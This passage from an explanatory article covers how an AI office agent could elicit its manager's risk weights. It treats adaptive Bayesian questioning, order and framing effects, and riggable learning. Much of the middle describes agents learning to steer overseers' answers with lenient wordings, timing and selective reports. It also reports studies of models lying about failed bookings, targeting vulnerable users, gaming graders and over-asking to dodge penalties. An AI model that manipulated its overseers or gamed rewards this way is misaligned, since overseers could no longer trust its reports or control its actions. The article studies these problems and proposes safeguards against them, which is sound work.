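| The $50 set | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.22 | $5 | $50 | $800 |

The agent next looks for a question whose answer differs between the two sets. For example, it could ask whether losing 40 hours is worse than exposing 500 records. The leak is as bad as losing $2,500 under both sets, but the lost hours come to $3,000 under the $75 set and $2,000 under the $50 set. Asking whether exposing 1,000 records is worse than wasting $2,000 would be useless, because the leak is worse under both sets.

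The usefulness of a question also depends on how often people answer it wrongly. An agent that is evenly divided between two possibilities has one bit of uncertainty. If 15% of the manager's answers contradict their own weights, the expected information from the question is

1 + 0.15 × log₂(0.15) + 0.85 × log₂(0.85) = 0.39 bits

The agent would do this calculation for every question on its list and ask the one with the highest result. The same method works with hundreds of candidate sets, but the arithmetic is longer.

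Once the manager answers, the agent updates the odds with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this answer under the $75 set / chance of this answer under the $50 set)

If the manager says the lost hours are worse, the odds on the $75 set rise from 1 to 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, which is a probability of 85%. The agent keeps choosing questions and updating the odds until it meets a stopping rule, such as 95% certainty in one set.

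### When to stop

The stopping rule is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the agent assumes that 1% of answers are wrong when 15% actually are. After one answer, it will calculate that it is 99% certain and stop, but it will be wrong 15% of the time.

An agent that correctly assumes 15% is only 85% certain after one answer, so it continues. If the next answer points the other way, the odds return to even. It stops when one set is two answers ahead, which gives odds of

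(0.85 / 0.15)² = 32.1

and a certainty of about 97%. It will be wrong about 3% of the time.

| Error rate the agent assumes | Lead needed to stop | Average number of questions | Certainty the agent reports | How often it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 answer | 1 | 99% | 15% |
| 15% | 2 answers | 2.7 | 97% | 3% |

So an average of fewer than two extra questions cut the errors by four-fifths. A rate of 15% is realistic for hard choices. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. For some repeated comparisons, 10–18% of a person's answers differed from the one they usually gave.

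The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Suppose instead that in 15% of sessions the opening question biases the manager towards the wrong set, and every later answer favours that set too. The agent then gets its lead of two after two answers and reports 97% certainty, but it is wrong 15% of the time.

The agent should also consider whether an answer is worth the manager's time. In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) analyze a setting where a language model can either ask about a user's preferences or guess them from what similar users want. In their basic version, the burden of answering one question cancels out the benefit of one extra correct guess. More questions help if the answers reveal a lot about the user's other preferences, but in some cases it is best to ask none.

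Asking for approval of the archive move takes one question, while settling the value of an hour takes nearly three. The extra questions make sense only if the agent expects to use that value for other decisions.

### What adaptive questioning takes for granted

Keswani and colleagues identify three common assumptions behind adaptive questioning: preferences are stable and don't depend on the sequence of questions, the agent uses the right kind of model, and the answers contain limited noise. To test what happens when each assumption fails, they simulated people whose weights they knew. The simulated people answered up to 50 comparisons, chosen either at random or by one of two adaptive methods. One method picked the comparison whose answer was hardest to predict from its current estimate. The other, a Bayesian method, picked the comparison expected to give the most information, as the office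 agent does.

To test stability, the researchers made each simulated person change their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 answers. With five attributes, the Bayesian method often recovered and overtook random questioning within 10 or 20 more answers. With ten attributes and a late or drastic change, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They were still choosing questions based on answers that reflected the old weights.

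The researchers also fitted simple weighted sums to people who actually used if-then rules, combined attributes, or relied on information the method didn't have. Adaptive questioning kept an advantage when the weighted sum was close to how people decided, but lost most of it when the two differed greatly. The office agent would have this kind of problem with a manager who thinks lost hours matter only after a leak.

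The Bayesian method still beat random questioning when the noise came from people with fixed weights who sometimes made mistakes comparing two close options. Adaptive questioning offered little or no advantage when the weights themselves varied from one question to the next.

The office agent has only three harms to consider, so its case is among the easier ones simulated. But the simulated people changed their weights at a set time, regardless of which questions they had answered, so the simulations don't show what happens when the questions cause the change.

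Keswani and colleagues suggest that if people's first answers are unstable, the method could ignore them or count recent ones more heavily. That makes sense if the manager is gradually working out a view. But if the questions are pushing the manager's weights in one direction, the latest answers are the most distorted, and the agent should trust the early ones more.

Tests with artificial users can miss this problem. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to ask about people's taste in films, starting with general questions, such as favourite genres, and moving to specific ones. They tested it on a second language model that answered from a fixed profile, so the test could not show whether a real person's tastes would shift during the conversation.

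### The dispute over bias

Market researchers disagree about whether adaptive questioning biases results even when people's preferences stay the same. In conjoint analysis, people compare products that differ in several features so that researchers can estimate how much they value each feature. One popular method uses a person's earlier answers to choose pairs of products that the person should find about equally attractive.

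Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that using earlier answers to choose questions with closely matched options makes less valuable features look too valuable relative to the others. A random error in an early answer affects which question comes next, so the errors no longer average out. In their data, the bias was roughly as large as ordinary errors in people's answers.

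Suppose, for example, that the manager values an hour at $75 but is equally likely to say $60 or $90. The agent accepts an answer of $90, but if it hears $60 it asks again and averages the two answers. Half the time the estimate is $90, and the other half it averages $67.50. The overall average is $78.75 instead of $75, even though neither answer is biased on its own.

Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that a researcher can ignore how the questions were chosen if the analysis is based on the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded answers under each candidate set of weights. For two questions, the probability of everything after the opening question is

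P(answer 1 | question 1, weights) × P(question 2 | question 1, answer 1) × P(answer 2 | question 2, weights)

The middle term describes how the agent picked its second question. That choice depends on the first question and answer, which the agent has on record, and not directly on the manager's weights. The term is therefore the same for every candidate set of weights and cancels when the agent compares them.

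The stopping example illustrates the reply, since the 97% certainty the agent reported was correct even though it used the manager's answers to decide when to stop. Hauser and Toubia are also right that some estimates will be off on average over many repetitions. Their point is largely about how a procedure performs over repeated use, while the reply is about what to conclude from a particular set of answers.

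The reply holds only if the agent keeps every answer that influenced its choice of questions, it has the right model of the manager's errors, and the weights stay the same throughout. An agent that wrongly assumes a 1% error rate will have the wrong degree of certainty even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

If the first question changes the overseer's weights, the reply fails, because the probability of the second answer then depends on both questions. Suppose a manager would have valued an hour at $50 in a neutral setting. The agent is unsure about that value, so it asks three questions about lost work. Each one reminds the manager of missed deadlines, and by the end the manager's answers fit a value of $75. The agent may describe the manager's current view correctly but miss that its own questions helped produce it. This can happen even if the agent isn't choosing questions to serve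 its own ends.

In principle, the agent could add the order effect to its model. But to estimate the effect, it needs to see how people answer the same question at different points in a session. Some of the order has to be random, because if the agent always chooses the order based on earlier answers, it can't easily tell whether a later answer reflects the order or the preferences that led to that order.

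### A mixed design

The office agent could combine fixed and adaptive questions in one session of about eight minutes.

| Stage | Questions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed core | 3, in random order | To get answers that don't depend on the agent's choices |
| Adaptive | Up to 4 | To settle the weights that affect pending decisions |
| Repeats | 2 from the core | To see whether the answers have moved |

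The core questions compare each pair of the three harms once, so each harm appears twice. The agent fixes the amounts in advance and uses a random number generator to set the order. Randomizing doesn't remove the order effect for one manager on one day, but it stops the agent from choosing the effect's direction. Using a new random order at each later session, or for each overseer if there are several, lets the agent begin to estimate the effect.

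In the adaptive stage, the agent assumes each answer has a 15% chance of being wrong. It stops at 95% certainty, or sooner if every plausible set of weights leads to the same decisions. If two questions are about equally informative, it asks the one about the harm it has mentioned less. In the two-candidate example, starting from even odds, about 6.5% of sessions would still be undecided after four questions. In those sessions, the agent should stop and ask for approval of any action that depends on which candidate is right.

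Repeated questions need care because people may remember their earlier answers. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, thought that people would almost certainly repeat their first answer to many questions, even after answering another question in between. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this with 325 people and 12 pairs of issues. Participants rated one issue from 0 to 100, rated the other, and then rated the first again. They also memorized numbers, which made it harder to remember their earlier ratings.

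Many ratings changed when people gave them again. The standard deviation of a person's changes averaged about 10 points, but it was under 3.5 for a quarter of the participants and over 15 for another quarter. For 10 of the 12 pairs, repeat ratings of the first issue were more closely related to ratings of the second issue than the original ratings were, which suggests that answering the question in between pulled people's ratings towards that answer. But no group rated the same issue twice without a question in between, so some of the changes may have been random.

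The office agent can reduce the effect of memory by halving both amounts when it repeats a question. If it asked in the core whether losing 40 hours was worse than exposing 500 records, it can later ask about 20 hours and 250 records. The answer should be the same as long as each harm gets worse in proportion to its size.

One changed answer means little. With a 15% error rate, two answers to the same question will differ by chance

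2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5%

of the time. Both repeats will change by chance only about 6.5% of the time. If both move towards the harm that the adaptive questions mentioned most, the agent has good reason to suspect its own questions. Two unchanged answers are reassuring, but they don't show that the manager would say the same next week.

Suppose the core answers fit the $50 set, but the adaptive answers and the repeats fit the $75 set. As with the two slider answers, the agent should keep both hourly values and let the manager choose between them, rather than combine all the answers and report high certainty. It should also tell the manager that the later questions were mostly about lost work.

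## Removing the agent's incentive to steer the answers

In the examples so far, the agent biased the manager's answers only by accident. But developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and the office agent finishes more tasks if the manager's weights rarely require it to ask for approval. It therefore gains from any wording, order or starting value that produces lenient weights.

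### How a reward for finished tasks changes the questions

Suppose the agent can ask the manager about wasted money in two ways. If it asks "How bad would it be to lose $2,000 of the firm's money?", the manager gives a weight of 0.35. If it asks "How bad would it be if $2,000 of subscriptions turned out to be useless?", the manager gives 0.15. The agent uses the original loss score, with a range of $2,000 and a threshold of 0.10. When a purchase risks only money, the agent has to ask whenever the expected loss is above $571 with the first weight, or $1,333 with the second.

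If the expected losses from the agent's purchases are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, it has to ask about 71% of them under the first weight and 33% under the second. If it earns one point for each purchase it completes alone and an average of 0.6 for each one it asks about (because the manager sometimes refuses or replies too late), it averages 0.71 points per purchase with the first wording and 0.87 with the second.

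Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. An agent that starts by picking between the two wordings at random will, on average, earn more reward after using the second. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the second wording by 1.15, the odds will rise from even to about 16 to 1 after 20 rounds, and the agent will use that wording 94% of the time. The agent can learn this without planning to deceive anyone or knowing why the manager answers differently. Anyone reading its questions would find them polite and accurate.

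Changing the units doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the firm uses dollar totals and the $1,000 limit instead. A lower weight on money now raises the dollar values assigned to records and hours. If the weights on records and hours stay in the same proportion to each other, the archive move comes to $1,404 when money has a weight of 0.15, which is over the limit, and $595 when the weight is 0.35, which is under it. The agent would therefore gain from the first wording.

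Something similar happened with Composer, a commercial coding agent that Cursor trains on the responses of real users. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was never penalized for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have dropped sharply if the team hadn't noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

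Composer's questions had become a way to avoid a penalty, though there is no sign that they changed what users wanted. Some developers also reward questioning directly. The training method in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) adjusts an agent's reward according to when and how it asks, for instance by penalizing later questions when a user will answer questions only at the start. Such rewards could easily affect how an agent words its questions too.

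### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes agents that learn what their goal should be while pursuing it. Its main example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child would earn a reward of 10 as a banker and 1 as a doctor. Whether the child can steer the answer toward banking by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the child knows beforehand about the parents' recommendations.

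| What the child knows | Effect of choosing a parent | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | None, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other | None on average, but it decides the career if the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
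| The mother will say banking and the father medicine | It decides the career | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child isn't really learning anything. Choosing whom to ask is the same as choosing the career.

A learning process is unriggable if its expected result doesn't depend on how the learner acts. For a weight, this means that

expected weight = Σ P(h | policy) × w(h)

is the same for every policy the agent could follow. Here h is a complete record of what the agent did and observed, w(h) is the weight it learns from that record, and the sum covers all possible records. The full definition requires this from every point partway through the process as well as from the start.

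In uninfluenceable learning, which is more demanding, outside facts fix the target and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out. In symbols,

P(goal | h) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | h)

where the sum covers the possible states of the world. The record h changes the probability of each state, but not the goal that goes with it.

Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction. Suppose the manager has a fixed weight on money that is equally likely to be 0.15 or 0.35. If the agent asks a question that reveals the weight perfectly, its estimate becomes 0.15 or 0.35. If the answer is right 80% of the time, its estimate becomes 0.19 or 0.31. If it asks nothing, its estimate stays at 0.25. The average estimate is 0.25 in all three cases, so the agent can't push it down by choosing what to ask.

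The converse holds only in a limited sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected goal after every possible record, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough, but the goals in those worlds may be strange. Suppose each of the two wordings is equally likely to produce 0.15 or 0.35, independently of the other, and the agent adopts the answer to whichever one it asks. The uninfluenceable counterpart could assign a "true" weight of 0.45 to a manager who would answer 0.35 to both wordings, and 0.05 to one who would answer 0.15 to both. The expected goals would match, but nobody would defend these weights as the manager's priorities.

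An agent can also exploit an unriggable process. In another example from the same paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white victory whatever it does. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then loses on purpose.

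Riggable processes have worse effects. If the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career follows, the child will still ask her and get 9 points rather than ask the father and get 1. An office agent might put up with a long delay to get a lenient answer. Armstrong and colleagues also simulated agents on a small grid, where some avoided asking at all. When both parents were going to say medicine, an agent that asked neither could keep a goal that was half banking and half medicine. It went straight for the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own mixed goal, but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

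The office agent could do the same. If it uses a default weight of 0.25 until it asks, and can predict that the manager will say 0.35, it gains by postponing the question. Someone else therefore has to control when the agent asks, as well as what it asks.

### Choosing between two wordings

The choice between the two wordings about money is like the child's choice of parent. If the agent uses the lenient wording with probability p, the expected weight is

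0.35 − 0.20 × p

An agent that controls p and gains from a low weight will set p to 1 and learn a weight of 0.15. If a coin outside the agent's control picks the wording, p is 0.5 and the expected weight is 0.25. Asking with both wordings every time and averaging the answers also gives 0.25. In both cases, the agent cannot change the expected weight within the procedure.

An agent that doesn't know which wording draws more lenient answers can't use wording to steer them. But this protection disappears with experience. An agent that has questioned 50 managers, or whose training in effect included such sessions, may have learned which wording makes answers more lenient.

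The coin and the average have the same expected weight but don't work equally well. For example, suppose a purchase has an expected loss of $1,000, half the range.

| Procedure | Weight on money | Score of the purchase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent picks the wording | 0.15 | 0.075 | Goes ahead |
| Outside coin picks | 0.35 or 0.15 | 0.175 or 0.075 | Goes ahead half the time |
| Both asked and averaged | 0.25 | 0.125 | Needs approval |
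| Both asked, and either score can trigger approval | 0.35 and 0.15 | 0.175 and 0.075 | Needs approval |

If a new coin toss sets the weight each month, the agent can delay its large purchases until a month when the weight is 0.15. The weight still averages 0.25 over the year, but it is 0.15 when the agent spends the most. As in the chess example, the agent can decide what depends on the toss even though it can't change the odds.

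Letting the agent repeat a session causes a similar problem. Suppose the agent may rerun the session whenever the manager seemed distracted, and it finds signs of distraction only after an answer of 0.35. Allowing one repeat then lowers the expected weight from 0.25 to 0.20.

Asking each question in both wordings avoids these problems and adds one question per harm. The firm can keep both answers, as with the two sliders, instead of averaging them, and require approval if either score is above the threshold. The agent then can't gain by choosing one wording over the other.

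### What a fixed procedure leaves open

An unriggable procedure can still give the wrong weight. If someone approves two wordings of the question that both mention useless subscriptions, the answers might give weights of 0.15 and 0.13. The average would be 0.14 whatever the agent did, and the agent could risk about $1,429 without asking. If the agent drafted the list of approved wordings, it would regain its influence over the weight by choosing what to put on the list.

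The agent also talks to the manager between sessions. In its weekly reports, it might describe the purchases that paid off and leave out those that didn't, without saying anything false. By the next session, the manager's answers to the two wordings might have fallen from 0.35 and 0.15 to 0.27 and 0.13. The average would be 0.20, and the agent could then risk $1,000 without asking, up from $800, even though the coin and the fixed list had worked as designed.

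*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a broader version of this, "preference laundering", in which long interaction with a system makes the system's own objectives part of what its users want. The paper warns that personalization carries this risk because a model that knows a person's values and biases can tailor its arguments to them, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. Withholding that knowledge from an office agent would make it less useful, since it needs to know a lot about its manager to do its job.

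Armstrong and colleagues propose giving the agent a counterfactual goal. An agent told to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write that goal on its own. It gains nothing from tampering with the envelope if it is told to pursue the goal that person would have written had nobody switched it on. For the office, the equivalent is the weight the manager would have given if the agent had never worked there. Nobody can observe that weight, but the weight the manager gives in a session before the agent starts work comes close.

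The approximation gets worse as circumstances change, so the firm should let the manager revise the weights. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so the firm can't remove every opportunity for influence.

### Whose preferences count when an agent can change them

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is not enough to tell the agent to serve the manager's real preferences. Standard models of decision-making give a person one fixed set of preferences. The paper's model lets them change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does, so someone has to specify which preferences to use when judging the outcome.

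In their simplest example, a recommendation system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob objects to the first one, which he values at −100 points by his original standards. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at 100 points. If the system maximizes Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each moment, and plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert him.

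Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it can fail in other ways. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. In another example, which the researchers adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he hates once he is living it.

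Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count.

| Preferences that count | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so any influence that wins approval is allowed |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock in old views, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
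| Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on the system helping people improve their views, and can still reward influence |
| Those of each moment, if the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often allows little except doing nothing |
| Those of the present moment, with no planning ahead | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays immediately |
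| One set that someone has judged to be correct | Someone has to make that judgment, and serving those preferences may still change them |
| Every set the person could come to have, each of which must rate the system at least as good as doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

Making an agent plan only one step ahead removes some incentives to influence people but exposes others. Influence often takes time to produce a reward, so a short horizon removes the incentive in those cases. But clickbait gets clicks immediately, and an agent must plan further ahead to account for users losing trust in its recommendations. An office agent that is rewarded for each purchase could still gain from a lenient wording if the next purchase comes up in the same session.

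Carroll and colleagues find a drawback to every rule, even though they assume that the system already knows how each action would change the person's preferences. An agent that predicted its manager perfectly would therefore face the same choice. Their examples are deliberately simple and show that each rule can fail, not how often it does in practice. The firm has to decide which failure it minds least. Fixing the weights before the agent starts work is close to the rule that uses the person's original preferences, and its main risk is that the weights become outdated. Regular reviews reduce that risk, but the agent's reports could then affect the answers.

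### Evidence from trained models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the closest experimental evidence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and mostly behaved well. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

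In one task, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to make the user doubt whether the trip was a good idea. Casting doubt on the trip is a lot like steering how a manager weighs the risks, since the model was changing what the user wanted to suit what it could deliver.

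Williams and colleagues tried filtering the training data by having another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This stopped the booking model from lying, but it learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the filter to detect. A firm that checks its agent's questions only for false statements could have the same problem.

The models also learned which users to target. In a task where simulated users asked for personal advice, only 2% of them rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and behaved well with almost everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) were no worse than before training.

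These experiments used no real people, and the researchers chose tasks in which they expected manipulation to be rewarded. Williams and colleagues reply that even a small minority of users who reward bad behaviour could be enough to produce it. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback misled real evaluators about factual and coding questions. An office agent that has read its manager's mail for a year may know that manager better than a model usually knows its paid evaluators.

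Later company reports support part of this. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to this behavior, along with other changes. The company's automated evaluations had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

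*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a conversational model, reports a bias against clarifying questions. Users often left an early question unrated and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer instead, so a model that predicted these ratings favoured long answers over questions. The developers decided that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct training target. This reward would have encouraged too few questions, whereas Composer learned to ask too many, so the direction of the bias depends on the details of the reward.

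An agent might also behave well only because it expects someone to grade its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output. Reward-seeking is hard to observe directly because a model trying to serve its users behaves identically to one trying to score well whenever serving users also earns a high score.

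Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and users disagreed about code style. One copy learned that the grader rewards a certain style and users prefer the opposite. The other learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles, and the size of the difference measures reward-seeking.

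They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it couldn't finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
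|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, according to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty therefore depended mostly on what it thought would score well. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The paper also reports that the grader's influence grew during training on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the growth was less clear on some.

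Højmark and colleagues checked the method on two models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one choice of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

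None of these studies shows an agent choosing its questions to get lenient risk weights. The models in Williams et al. influenced simulated users, Composer used questions to avoid penalties, and the o3 experiments had no overseer stating priorities. The studies make it plausible that an agent rewarded for finishing tasks would learn to steer the weights, but they don't indicate how often or how strongly it would do so.

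Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could let two copies of an agent choose between two accurate wordings of a question, reward one copy for finishing tasks and the other for predicting people's later considered judgments, and compare how often each copy chose the lenient wording. They would need real people to measure how much the wording changed the weight given to each risk.

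### Comparing the safeguards

There is little reason to rely on telling the agent to ask neutral questions, although that would be the easiest safeguard. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task conflicted. An instruction to be honest made almost no difference: 28 of 100 agents made false claims with it, compared with 30 without it. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was doubtful or false and then made it anyway. Of these, 18 first found reasons to dismiss the doubt. Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their models, which nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

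A firm can instead have the questions asked by a separate program, or a person, with no stake in whether the agent finishes its purchases. Such a program could be trained like Montazeralghaem and colleagues' film questioner. They removed answers step by step from a known profile and trained a model to ask questions that would recover them, so its goal was to recover the profile, not to complete a task. But if the questioner and the agent share a memory, or the same training has shaped both, the questioner may not be independent in practice.

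*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a related idea to training. Normally, an agent gets feedback on the action it took, so it can gain from an action that corrupts the feedback. Under decoupled approval, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on another, which it samples independently. The paper proves that this removes the incentive to tamper if tampering affects the feedback on all actions equally. This condition might hold for a report that put the manager in a good mood about everything, but it would not hold for one that made only wasted money seem harmless.

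Fixing the wording of the questions in advance takes little work and prevents the agent from choosing how to frame them. Fixed wording is harder to combine with adaptive questioning, but the two are compatible if each question is chosen from an approved list by a published formula. The firm should not let training that rewards finished tasks adjust that formula, and someone other than the agent should write any new questions for the list.

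The most direct remedy is to stop the reward from depending on the answers. Suppose the agent earned one point for handling each purchase as the weights require, whether by completing it alone or by referring it to the manager. It would then average one point per purchase with either wording. But referring a purchase takes less work than completing one, so the agent might exaggerate the expected losses to refer more of them, which would repeat Composer's mistake in a new form. The developer also has to reward finished work less, even though that is what most customers are paying for.

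Logs can reveal the effects of the incentive, though they don't remove it. The agent's software should store every question, answer and starting value where the agent can't edit them, along with the agent's messages to the manager since the previous session. The agent's written reasoning is less reliable evidence of steering. In tests for reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in about 30% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in about 40%.

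If a fair coin was supposed to pick the wording, an auditor can calculate how suspicious a record is. A fair coin would pick the lenient wording in at least 14 of 20 sessions about 6% of the time, so that record wouldn't prove much. It would pick the lenient wording in at least 70 of 100 sessions only about once in 25,000 times. A single firm may need years to hold 100 sessions, so the developer or an outside auditor would have to pool records from many firms.

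Pooling can hide an agent that steers only a few people. Suppose 1,000 managers each have one session, and the agent always uses the lenient wording with the 20 who are easiest to influence. On average, this would produce about 510 lenient sessions instead of 500, a difference well within chance. Auditors therefore also need to compare groups, such as new managers with experienced ones.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
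|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questioner | Questions chosen to help finish tasks | The agent's other conversations with the manager; shared memory or training | A second program, or a person's time |
| Wordings fixed in advance | Choosing a lenient frame | A biased list; control over timing | Less flexibility when new harms arise |
| Reward that ignores the answers | The gain from lenient weights | Other incentives, such as referring too much | Less pressure on the agent to finish work |
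| Logs that others can audit | Steering that stays hidden | Subtle or rare steering | Storage, privacy and an auditor's time |

The office could easily combine most of these. On scheduled dates, the manager fills in a short form that covers each harm in both approved wordings. Any comment from the agent comes after the form's own text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends the same order for approval requests, with the surrounding software's own reason shown before the agent's words. Otherwise, a calm explanation from the agent can make a dangerous command look safe.

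The manager will sometimes want to change a weight between sessions, perhaps after a conversation with the agent. The firm shouldn't forbid this, because the manager may have noticed a real mistake. It can apply both the old and new weights until the next scheduled session and require approval if either set puts an action above the threshold. If the manager lowers the weight on money from 0.25 to 0.15, the $1,000 purchase will still need approval until then. The agent therefore gains nothing immediately by persuading the manager to lower the weight, though the manager may have to approve a few extra purchases.

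## Testing the answers and estimating the weights

An agent that can't gain from steering its manager's answers still has to find out how reliable they are. After a session with the fixed form, the firm may find that the manager valued a lost hour at $75 under one approved wording and $50 under the other. The wording, the order of the questions or an ordinary slip may have caused the gap. A few planned tests help separate these causes, and a statistical model can then turn the answers into estimates of the weights.

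### Five tests

The agent should first repeat some questions later, unchanged, to measure how often the manager's answers vary. It needs that figure to interpret every other test. Next it reverses the order, then changes the frame, then varies the range. Finally, it estimates the weights from most of the answers and tries to predict the rest.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
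| Repeat a question later | Random error, missing opinions and changes of mind, though not which of these it is | Any bias that is the same both times |
| Reverse the order | Influence from earlier questions; a habit of picking the last option | An anchor or wording that appears in both orders |
| Change the frame | Effects of wording or of a starting value | A bias that both versions share |
| Vary the range | Weights that grow too little with the range | Which of the implied exchange rates is right |
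| Predict held-back choices | A wrong formula, such as one that ignores how two harms combine | A bias that also affects the held-back choices |

Changing how a question is framed is a fair test only if both versions mean the same thing. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether a response is accurate and then whether it is accurate and complete. The second question adds a requirement, so a different answer isn't a framing effect.

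The prediction test needs a realistic target. If the manager departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, even perfect weights will predict only about 17 of 20 held-back choices. They would predict 12 or fewer less than 1% of the time, so a score that low suggests that the weights or the formula are wrong.

None of the five tests can reliably detect when overseers understand a word differently. Suppose the manager counts an hour as lost whenever the computers are down, while the firm's owner counts it only if someone has to work late. Both could answer consistently in every test, and the agent would conclude that they disagree about the value of time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews to find such problems, and statistical checks for questions that work differently in different groups. In a small office, the agent can describe a case, such as a two-hour outage during which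 the staff caught up on filing, and ask each overseer how many hours were lost.

### How often people change their answers

The office agent's assumed error rate of 15% is consistent with the kidney choices in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024). Online participants chose between two fictional patients in each of 60 scenarios per session, and could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The same six scenarios appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize.

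In the first study, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their children, their drinking and their criminal records. The second study used five features, including time on the waiting list, and showed each repeated scenario twice per session. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only those who gave at least half of the 600 answers, which left 19 and 52.

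When nearly everyone agreed on a scenario, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. The paper's summary gives the range of 10–18% for controversial scenarios, but the paper's figures for individual scenarios run from about 10% to 14%. In the second study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one of the six scenarios.

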